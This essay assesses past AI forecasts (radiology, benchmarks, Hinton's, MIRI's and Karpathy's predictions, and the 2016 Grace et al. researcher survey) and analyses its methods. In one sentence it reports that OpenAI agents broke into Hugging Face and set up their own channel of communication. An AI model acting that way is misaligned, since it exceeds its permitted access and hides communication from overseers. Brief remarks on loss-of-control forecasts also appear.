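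The difference between passing a test and doing a job matters most in radiology. According to Gans, diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. If software had taken over all diagnosis during that period and the other duties had grown in line with caseloads, the work left for people would have fallen by only about a sixth, to 83% of the 2018 total (1.25 × ⅔).

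Regulation explains slow progress in radiology better than in driverless cars. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, however accurate the software is. A company that retrains its model must also apply for approval again. Private insurers hesitate too, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. By contrast, California allowed Waymo to build a large service and banned it from freeways only after repeated incidents, so the regulator was mostly responding to unreliable driving. Regulation may have slowed the spread of driverless taxis, but these events give little reason to think it was the main cause of the missed targets for 2021.

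Hardware explains less of the delay in both cases. Reading a scan requires no robot, and a car's software only has to control steering, power and brakes. But hardware makes growth expensive, because every new city needs cars, charging points and cleaning staff. Waymo raised $5.6 billion for its expansion in 2025.

Hardware is a much better explanation for the delay in the household robots that Brooks expected to see in laboratories by now. A humanoid robot has around 80 joints to control, and in 2018 Brooks wrote that the robotic hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. Since then, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, but he reports very slow progress on hands with fingers. He also says no current robot can sense and control force well enough to help an elderly person out of bed safely.

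## Who said they were surprised, and what did they change their minds about?

In 2015, Hinton told Nick Bostrom that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The next year, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He was too optimistic about radiology, and he has since abandoned the 2070 date as far too pessimistic. That date is on record because a journalist wrote it down. Most people who say that AI's progress surprised them left no record of what they had expected.

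### Earlier views on record

Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision researcher who later helped found OpenAI, wrote down his expectations twice. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he discussed a benchmark of photographs in ten categories. The best system got about 80% right, while Karpathy got about 94% on 400 photographs he labelled himself. He guessed that software would struggle to go above 80%, but that 85 to 90% might be possible. He later labelled ImageNet photographs too, and his 5.1% error rate became the human score that Microsoft claimed to have beaten.

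His main reason was that the training set seemed too small to cover everything in the test, which he concluded after looking up the training photographs most similar to the test ones. In 2015 he added a note that his prediction was "way off", since systems had reached 95%. The training set had not grown, so newer methods must have got more out of the same photographs than he thought possible.

A later result partly excuses Karpathy's prediction. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested a broad range of deep learning systems on new photographs, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. That drop would take a 95% system to between 85 and 91%, close to the range he predicted. But he was predicting scores on the original test, and the 80% system of 2011 would probably have done worse on new photographs too.

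Karpathy published a gloomier post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, on 22 October 2012, the same autumn that AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. It is about a photograph of President Obama pressing his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself. To understand the joke, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections and that the aide is standing on a scale, which takes up very few pixels. The viewer also has to know that a foot on the scale raises the reading, that the aide can't see the foot, and that people worry about their weight.

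Karpathy doubted that much more data and a better learning algorithm would be enough. He thought crucial pieces were missing, and that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. He called the state of the field "pathetic when we consider the task ahead". Twelve years later, in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, Eversberg (2024) used the same photograph to measure how far AI had come.

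Karpathy wrote only that AI was "very, very far" from this goal, so nobody can work out how much earlier or later than he expected progress came. His doubts about the method are easier to check. One ability on his list was reasoning about what other people know and feel. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, cites a psychologist's finding that the language model GPT-3 answered 40% of classic test questions of this kind correctly, and its successor GPT-4 95%. Neither model had a body, and both had learned mainly from text. But the questions were written, and the models may have seen similar ones during training. The result is evidence that this one ability doesn't require a body, but it doesn't show that a model would spot the toe on the scale.

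In a 2025 interview (*Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast*), Karpathy described AlexNet as the first of perhaps two or three dramatic shifts he had lived through, and he expected more. Yet he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities across most kinds of thinking, was about a decade away. He based this on an intuition formed over about 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out. The problems looked solvable to him, but difficult.

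In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would be one of the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do. He said it would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least 20 years. The next month, Google announced a neural network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

Poggio did not accept that he had been wrong. He told The New Yorker that the network had only learned associations between objects and words and did not understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how anyone could decide. His forecast, as quoted, was about describing images, so the captions, though often crude, were at least a partial success about 20 years early. If he had meant understanding, he needed to say beforehand what would count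 as understanding.

### Hinton's changing dates

Hinton gave his 2070 date at a Royal Society conference in 2015, three years after AlexNet, the network he invented with his students, won the ImageNet contest. Its success confirmed a method he had believed in for decades, but he still thought human-level AI was at least 55 years away.

He revised the date in public in 2023, when he left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and that he no longer did. Counted from 2015, 30 to 50 years would be 2045 to 2065. His recorded date was later than that and fits only "or even longer", so he remembered his earlier view as a little less extreme than it was. He may also have been remembering a later view, from around 2020.

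Hinton changed his mind because of the progress of language models. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he had at first expected such systems to be powerful but still worse than people at handling language. In a 2020 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he was already sure that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but he thought this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. He was confident in the method well before he shortened his timelines, and the results of 2012 to 2017 do not seem to have shortened them much.

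He was also already worried about control in 2015, when he told The New Yorker's reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He feared that governments would use AI to terrorise people, too. But he kept doing the research, because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". By 2023 he had changed his estimate of the date, and he considered the problem of control urgent enough to leave his job.

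The dates Hinton gives still vary. In August 2025 he called "between five and 20 years" a reasonable bet for AGI, or 2030 to 2045, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), a reposted CNN story. Fortune reports that he told CBS it could take ten years or less. In November 2026 he said AI could be more intelligent than people in three to ten years, or 2029 to 2036, according to Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper. The November range starts one year earlier than the August range and ends nine years earlier. He attached no probabilities to the ranges, so it is unclear how surprised he would be if 2036 passed without such a system.

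Hinton's latest revision came partly from another forecaster, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep AI under human control. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Field (2026) covered for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano described a high risk of losing that control within three years. Hinton says he had expected such dangers in about a decade and began to consider a much earlier date after learning of Christiano's forecasts, according to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The two men's warnings are therefore not fully independent.

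### What people said at the time

In January 2015, the physicist Max Tegmark hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers and people worried about the long-term risks of AI. It led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Several years earlier, the main professional association for AI researchers had held a meeting at Asilomar in California, where most participants doubted that AI could improve itself explosively and thought near-term problems deserved more attention. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, described the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

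The contrast suggests that safety research had become more respectable, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because the two meetings had different hosts and guests, and Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, exists to reduce such risks. The signatories did not have to agree on a date. The New Yorker reports that most researchers who took the questions seriously were busy with more immediate problems such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. There was some disagreement even at Asilomar, where David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term risks, was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

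Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, came closest to describing surprise across the field. He said in 2015 that he had been talking to quite a few of his contemporaries and that "pretty much everyone" saw progress they hadn't expected. This is useful evidence because Russell knew many researchers and was speaking at the time, but he was summarising private conversations and was already one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters.

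Russell's own example was a video of a four-legged robot that regained its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over. He declared the problem of locomotion "done". His surprise was reasonable, but the claim was premature, since in 2026 Brooks still knew of no robot that could get around almost any American home.

Russell told AI researchers that AI still needed breakthroughs but that breakthroughs can come overnight, and he did not replace one predicted date with another. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, took a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good argument against certainty that AI is far off, but it doesn't help estimate the odds, because many other dismissed ideas stayed impossible and people rarely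 retell those stories.

Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what AI researchers knew, although nobody yet knew how to put the parts together. He said AI was very far away if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, because researchers had found few of them, but might be much nearer if the brain depends on a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks.

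Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, was one of the few to give probabilities. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25% and the chance that nobody would ever build it at 10%, which leaves 65% for some time after 2030. That date is still about four years away, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 25% was a good estimate.

New organisations mostly avoided dates. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and they gave this uncertainty as a reason to prepare. But in May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought this was high enough to make the risks a priority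 for grants. The estimate alone does not show that he had been surprised.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said he had been surprised. At Davos in January 2017, he recalled paying little attention to the company's deep learning team at first because he had learned as a student in the 1990s that neural networks didn't work. He had changed his mind about neural networks as a method. His account relies on memory, but it is believable because it matches Malik's description of the mood in those years and doesn't particularly flatter Brin.

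### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, published the fullest written revision of the period. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that MIRI's researchers, on average, gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still thought there was a medium to high chance that it would take longer.

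MIRI gave several reasons for revising its expectations. AI was attracting more money and talent, leading laboratories had made AGI their stated goal, and their work looked more profitable. The technical reason was AlphaGo. MIRI's staff were impressed that existing techniques, with a lot of computing power, had met so few obstacles in a game that people find very hard, though they did not regard the program as a great conceptual advance. They concluded that matching human performance in other areas might need fewer new ideas than they had thought.

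This argument is stronger than noting that AlphaGo was early, because it would hold even if the program had arrived on schedule. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Programs could not practise this way for the two language tests of 2016, and they did badly on them. A sceptic in early 2017 could fairly have said that Go was unusually well suited to the method. In 2019, language models passed very similar tests, which supports MIRI's view that familiar techniques would go further than expected.

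The size of the revision can't be recovered, because "moderately higher" could describe a rise from 20% to 25% or from 20% to 35%. MIRI was more exact about its own research, publishing scores from 1 to 5 for the progress it predicted and the progress it made. Five of ten such predictions for 2015 and 2016 matched the outcome. MIRI could also have published a probability for 2035.

MIRI also changed how it worked. It gave more weight to its relationships with existing laboratories, since fewer new ones would have time to appear if AGI came soon. It kept some new research private, partly to avoid speeding up AGI. It began hiring software engineers to test safety ideas, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirms that its new projects relied much more on programming and experiments. These changes took time and money, so they are stronger evidence of a change of mind than a remark at a conference.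 But MIRI's fundraising had also grown, from $1.58 million in 2015 to $2.29 million in 2016, so it could probably have expanded without any change in its forecasts.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford also took the possibility of AGI arriving soon more seriously. FHI (2017) reported that Bostrom had started a project on what people working on AI safety could do if that happened, though this does not mean he expected it to.

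### People who saw no reason to revise

Many researchers followed the same results and kept their earlier views. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute that organised the science contest described earlier, told The New Yorker that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. He thought most computer scientists would expect it eventually, perhaps in a million years, so the disagreement was about the rate of progress. He accepted that he might be wrong, but he wanted evidence.

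Etzioni's ten years ended in 2025. By then language models could hold conversations and write code, which many people would call at least remotely like AI. If he meant a machine that matches people at everything, his forecast holds up much better. His request for evidence was reasonable in 2015. Researchers could show fast progress on particular benchmarks, but nobody knew how to use a lower ImageNet error rate to estimate how many years away human-level AI was.

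Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar view in its first report, published in September 2016. Its panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, reasoning that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face and set up their own way of communicating, an incident Christiano described in his Toronto lecture. This is at least a step towards what the panel thought unlikely, but it happened ten years after the report, which few people would call imminent.

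The psychologist Gary Marcus had doubts about deep learning as a method. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he accepted that it had produced the best results in speech, images and translation, but argued that it needed far more examples than people do and coped badly with situations unlike its training data. He thought researchers should combine it with other approaches. An essay in The New Yorker raised a related objection, comparing the search for one powerful learning mechanism to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all human thought by association in the 1950s. Marcus was not disputing the benchmark scores, so better scores could not answer this kind of objection.

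Marcus quoted a much more optimistic rule from Andrew Ng, a prominent supporter of deep learning. Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, either now or in the near future. Karpathy had estimated that people take half a second to look at the Obama photograph and laugh. By Ng's rule, getting the joke should have been easy for AI, but Karpathy had used it to show how much was missing. Ng and Karpathy could agree on every benchmark result and still disagree about this, because the time a task takes is a poor guide to how much knowledge it needs.

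Some researchers had practical reasons to think people were exaggerating the progress in vision. *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, a 2016 blog post, described running networks trained on ImageNet on film its author had shot in streets and corridors near his office. It argued that vision was far from solved and that such networks might not even be the right approach. Larry Zitnick of Facebook's AI laboratory also thought computers had a long way to go in reasoning about images, according to LDV's *Computers Still Have a Long Way to Go on Visual Reasoning*. These objections fit the evidence that ImageNet scores overstated what the software could do. They applied to the systems of 2016 and 2017, and are weaker as forecasts of what the same methods would do with more data and computing power.

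Others pointed to the field's record. Markoff (2016) wrote in the *New York Times* that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had told the Pentagon in the early 1960s that building a machine with human-level intelligence would take just a decade. This is a good reason to discount confident promises, but not to ignore the several years of new measurements available by 2016.

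Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, had less reason than most to revise his expectations. He had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and in *Helping robots see the big picture* he blamed their early failures on slow computers and too few labelled images. The events of 2012 confirmed what he already believed about the method. He disagreed with MIRI and others about safety, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions an exchange between him and a panel of safety researchers at a conference that January.

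According to Wright, LeCun thinks researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, dark surprises. Wright objects that language models' abilities to write code and to work out what people are thinking first emerged as by-products of training. This is a fair reply to the claim that there will be no surprises, but it doesn't settle whether people can keep control, since engineers often manage technologies whose details they can't fully predict.

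### Memory and selection

Unlike most people who describe their surprise, Wright could check his memory against something he had written. He interviewed Hinton in 1983 and published an article about AI the following year. Four decades later he reread it, then watched a 2018 lecture in which Hinton explained that language systems work better when people build no linguistic knowledge into them. Wright realised he had assumed that someone would have to explain the meanings of words to the machine. He thinks most AI researchers of the time assumed this too, and he doubts that even Hinton saw the full implications of his own approach. Wright had been wrong about how AI would work, but he doesn't say when he had expected it.

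gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft essay from 2019, relies more on memory. The author, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asks why he "and everyone else" had been wrong to ignore neural networks. His answer is that methods which make the best use of large computers often do worst on small ones. Suppose a hand-designed system scores 70% on a small computer and 75% on one a hundred times faster, while a neural network scores 50% and 90%. Researchers who have only small computers will sensibly choose the hand-designed system. Few people then work on networks, so the results stay poor, and the poor results seem to justify the neglect. When a single graphics chip becomes powerful enough for networks to win, years of delayed progress seem to arrive at once.

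This explanation fits the sudden fall in ImageNet errors and the success of neural networks once GPUs were cheap. It also implies that a method's poor record is weak evidence against it if nobody has tried it at large scale. But gwern came up with the explanation after he knew the result, and the same reasoning could excuse any failed method whose supporters say it needs more computing power. He admits he does not know which graph he should have believed beforehand.

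His recollection of Go is also less reliable than his explanation. He remembers that before AlphaGo, people expected a program to beat a professional in a few years and the world champion "in a decade or two". That matches the predictions of Coulom and Bostrom but leaves out Yamashita and Bowling, who had expected it much sooner. The word "everyone" is similarly too broad, because he mentions a few people who had predicted the success of neural networks.

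Some people remember the mid-2010s as slow. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's in Toronto, told the New Statesman after the release of ChatGPT that for most of his 17-year career "things seemed to be moving very slowly". Only six of those years came before AlexNet, so he must also be counting some of the period from 2012 to 2017 as slow. Rapid progress in language models may have made earlier progress look slow. Or he may never have found it fast, in which case the surprise of those years was less widespread than Russell believed.

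People can change even a well-documented prediction when they retell it. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled having predicted in 2016 that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This version omits his remark that it might take ten years, and turns a claim about accuracy into one about employment. These changes make his forecast look worse, so people do not always misremember in their own favour.

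Critics also choose which predictions to remember. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Huang is right about the radiology forecast, but Hinton's long-standing bet on neural networks succeeded, and his recent warnings concern years still to come. Hinton replied that he was describing a serious risk, not predicting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

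The same selection affects the evidence that AI surprised its researchers. If 1,000 researchers each made one casual remark about the future and 50 of those remarks turned out to be far too cautious, a journalist could collect the 50 and fill an article with experts who didn't foresee the breakthrough, even though the other 950 were roughly right. People remember Poggio's remark because Google published its captions a month later, and few would have quoted him if the captions had taken 20 years.

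## What did machine learning researchers predict in 2016?

A survey largely avoids the problem of selective memory because it collects forecasts from a whole group before the outcomes are known. In May and June 2016, starting less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and four co-authors asked machine learning researchers when computers would be able to do 32 specific tasks, four jobs, and all tasks. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. But rewording the question could move that date by decades.

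### The respondents and the questions

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to take part. The survey took about 12 minutes, and every tenth person who finished it received $250.

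The people who replied were somewhat less established than those who didn't. They averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues consider these differences small, and neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. Before the survey, a third of the respondents had thought little or very little about when human-level AI would arrive, while 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

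The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, including four of the 32 tasks. Half estimated the number of years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years.

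### Turning the answers into one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, whichever form the person answered. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, and the researchers chose the pair that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. They then averaged the curves, so the group's probability for a given year is the mean of the individual probabilities for that year.

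This average gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025. But among people who answered with probabilities, the median respondent gave HLMI only a 1% chance within ten years. A few high estimates can raise the mean far above the median. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is 10.8%. The 10% chance by 2025 therefore came mostly from a minority who expected HLMI very soon.

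Fitting the curves also loses some information. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly. In the 2023 edition of the survey, for example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98% (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Adamczewski found that using a more flexible kind of curve made little difference to the overall result. A gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks HLMI may never exist, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

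### Every task or every job

Some respondents answered a different version of the main question. They first forecast when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen. Finally, they forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

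The average forecast gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, by 2138, which is 77 years after the date forecast for HLMI. But full automation can't come later than HLMI, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could also do every job.

The contradiction does not come from the curve fitting, because it is just as clear in the simple medians that AI Impacts published:

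| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |

At 20 years, the estimates for the two versions differ by a factor of a thousand. The median estimate for when even the job of AI researcher would have a 50% chance of being automated was 50 years away, ten years later than for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people could also do AI research.

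Thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Someone who has just considered what a surgeon does all day may notice difficulties that are easy to miss when thinking about "every task", but people who have just named the hardest job they can think of may also give it too much weight. The list of jobs always came before the question about full automation, so the results can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the word "occupation".

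Nobody knows which version gives the better forecast. Adamczewski recommends combining them, though he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. He also found evidence that people report the forecast for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. Most readers therefore see only the earlier date and don't learn that the same group of researchers also gave a much later one.

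### Asking for a date or a probability

The HLMI answers contain a second inconsistency. People who gave dates put a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but people who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at only 30%. The two answers can be compared directly because of a typo in the probability question, which asked about 40 years instead of 50 like the others.

Different people answered the two forms, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Zhang and colleagues reported the same effect in a 2019 survey, where people who gave dates expected human-level AI in 57% less time.

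The specific tasks show the effect less consistently. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median 50% date was exactly ten years away, so the other group should have put the chance within ten years at about 50%. Its median was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The large number of answers of exactly ten years also suggests that people chose round numbers instead of estimating carefully.

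The gap was largest for the task of beating the best Go players with no more practice than those players had. (AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life.) People who gave dates expected a 50% chance within eight and a half years, while the others expected only a 10% chance within ten years. Only 42 people in total answered this question, so part of the gap may be random.

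One possible explanation is that a low probability feels like the cautious answer when people are asked how likely a dramatic event is, whereas asking when it will have a 50% chance of having happened makes them imagine that it will happen. The survey did not test this. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which form of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

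The choice of method also explains why several dates for HLMI circulate:

- 2061 comes from the average of all the fitted curves and includes both forms of the question.
- 2056 is the simple median of 40 years, counted from 2016, and includes only people who gave dates. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, gives this same median as 2057, probably because she counted from the year of publication. It is the more suitable figure for comparison with earlier surveys, which also asked for dates.
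- 2058 comes from Zhang and colleagues, who analysed the 2016 answers again and took the medians of the two numbers behind each fitted curve instead of averaging the probabilities.

These dates are only five years apart, but they all summarise answers about tasks. The answers about occupations are decades later, so the forecast is less precise than the dates may suggest.

### Disagreement among the respondents

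The strongest predictor of when a respondent expected HLMI was where they had studied as an undergraduate. Among those who had studied in Asia, the average forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years among those who had studied in North America. For the two largest national groups, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States.

Many respondents who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by 2016, and everyone in the survey had published at the same conferences, so different access to research is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. Whatever the cause, the technical results of the period did not lead researchers to agree on a date.

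The regional gap also depends on the question:

| Years until a 50% chance | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 |
| Every occupation | 104.2 | 168.6 |

The two groups almost agreed about when machines would replace truck drivers. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but did not expect them to replace AI researchers for 109 years. The groups therefore did not divide simply into one that expected fast progress and one that did not.

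Respondents seem not to have realized how much they disagreed. More than half answered "not much" when asked how far their own view of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from a typical AI researcher's. People who believe their view is typical have little reason to look for the arguments behind other people's dates.

Respondents also disagreed about what HLMI would lead to. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, compared with 20% for an extremely good one. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and about one in nine wanted less.

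### The 32 milestones

Predictions about specific tasks are easier to check than those about HLMI. Each question described a milestone, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could make a system do it within a year, even if none chose to. Between 24 and 52 people answered the question about each milestone.

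The average forecast put 20 of the 32 within ten years. The table gives examples, with the simple medians for both forms of the question.

| Milestone | Average forecast: years until 50% | Median answer: years until 50% | Median answer: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3.0 | 4 | 90% |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | 70% |
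| Fold laundry | 5.6 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 10 | 65% |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8.0 | 7 | 50% |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 7 | 25% |
| Beat the best Go players with human amounts of practice | 17.6 | 8.5 | 10% |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33.0 | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 35 | 5% |
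| Prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 43.4 | 50 | 5% |

Respondents expected all but three of these 32 abilities within 20 years. The exceptions were two in advanced mathematics and one in writing popular books. They gave a robot an even chance of beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets within 12 years, 22 years sooner than success in the Putnam. They evidently did not think that physical tasks would always be harder for machines than intellectual ones.

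Grace warns against comparing the forecasts for milestones with the forecasts for jobs. A job includes many tasks, and the questions about jobs seem to have drawn later answers in any case. The 50% date for replacing AI researchers is much later than the one for proving new theorems, but respondents did not necessarily think AI research was harder than mathematics. If they had been asked when AI would replace mathematicians, they would probably have given a later date than they gave for proving theorems.

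### Did researchers think progress had sped up?

The survey is also the best evidence from the period on whether researchers noticed faster progress. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents thought progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 10% thought it had been slower. A table in the same paper gives slightly different figures: 65% faster, 11% slower and 24% about the same.

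Respondents judged progress only in the research area they had worked in longest, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. They said how long they had worked in it and compared progress in the first and second halves of that time. Someone in robotics was therefore judging robotics, not machine learning as a whole. Only about 111 people answered, which gives the 67% figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The majority is still too large to be a sampling accident.

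This result is limited because respondents' careers were short. The median was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Most could not compare the deep learning boom with earlier decades from their own experience, and many had started after the boom began.

The answer also depends on how people measure progress, and two vision researchers could look at the same ImageNet scores and disagree about whether it sped up. The winning error rate fell by about 5.5 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2013, but only about four points a year between 2013 and 2015. As a share of the remaining error, however, the yearly fall rose from about 25% to 45%.

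People may also tend to find recent work more impressive. New researchers spend their first years learning the basics, and they hear about far more results once they know the field and its people. Older advances can seem obvious because everyone now uses them. Grace and colleagues had no similar survey from a quiet period to compare with, so they couldn't tell how strong this tendency is.

A small set of interviews gives rough evidence of whether AI progress was speeding up. From 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked experts he met about progress in their own areas over the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers. In 2012 Melanie Mitchell, Murray Shanahan and a few conference attendees all reported no noticeable change of pace. Of the six experts whose answers about pace Hanson collected between 2014 and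 2016, four reported acceleration and two a slowdown. Three of the four said the acceleration had happened within the previous five years.

So experienced researchers do not always say that recent progress is faster, though more of them did as the boom continued. This only modestly supports the survey result, because Hanson chose his experts informally and they worked in different areas. Together with the benchmark scores, it makes a real acceleration in many areas likely.

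Two-thirds of researchers said progress had sped up, but that doesn't mean they were all surprised. A researcher who had expected graphics chips to transform computer vision could have predicted the faster progress. Grace and colleagues did not ask what respondents had expected when they started, or measure how much faster progress had become.

### Extrapolating from each researcher's own area

Hanson asked about past progress because he thought experts could judge how far their own area had come more reliably than they could predict when human-level AI would arrive. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he began in 2012, he guessed that the parts of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. Several colleagues roughly agreed.

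If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, the whole distance takes t ÷ f years at the same pace, so t ÷ f − t years remain. An area that covered 10% in 20 years would need 200 years in total, with 180 to go. One that covered 5% in that time would have 380 to go. Hanson concluded that at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

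Grace and colleagues included this question in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median date of 2056 from the answers, compared with 2392 for Hanson's experts. For example, if a respondent had worked in an area for six years and thought it had covered 13% of the distance in that time, the rest would take about 40 years at the same rate, which also gives 2056.

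Much of the difference seems to come from experience, since Hanson questioned only people with at least 20 years in their area. The survey answers also imply later dates for people who had worked in their area longer:

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

Acceleration could produce this pattern even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose an area covers 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who has been there for all 20 years sees an average of 0.75% a year, and at that pace the remaining 85% would take about 113 years. A colleague who arrived for the last five sees 2% a year, which implies about 43 years. The newcomer's estimate is better if the faster pace lasts, but the veteran's may be better if progress slows.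 Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have seen.

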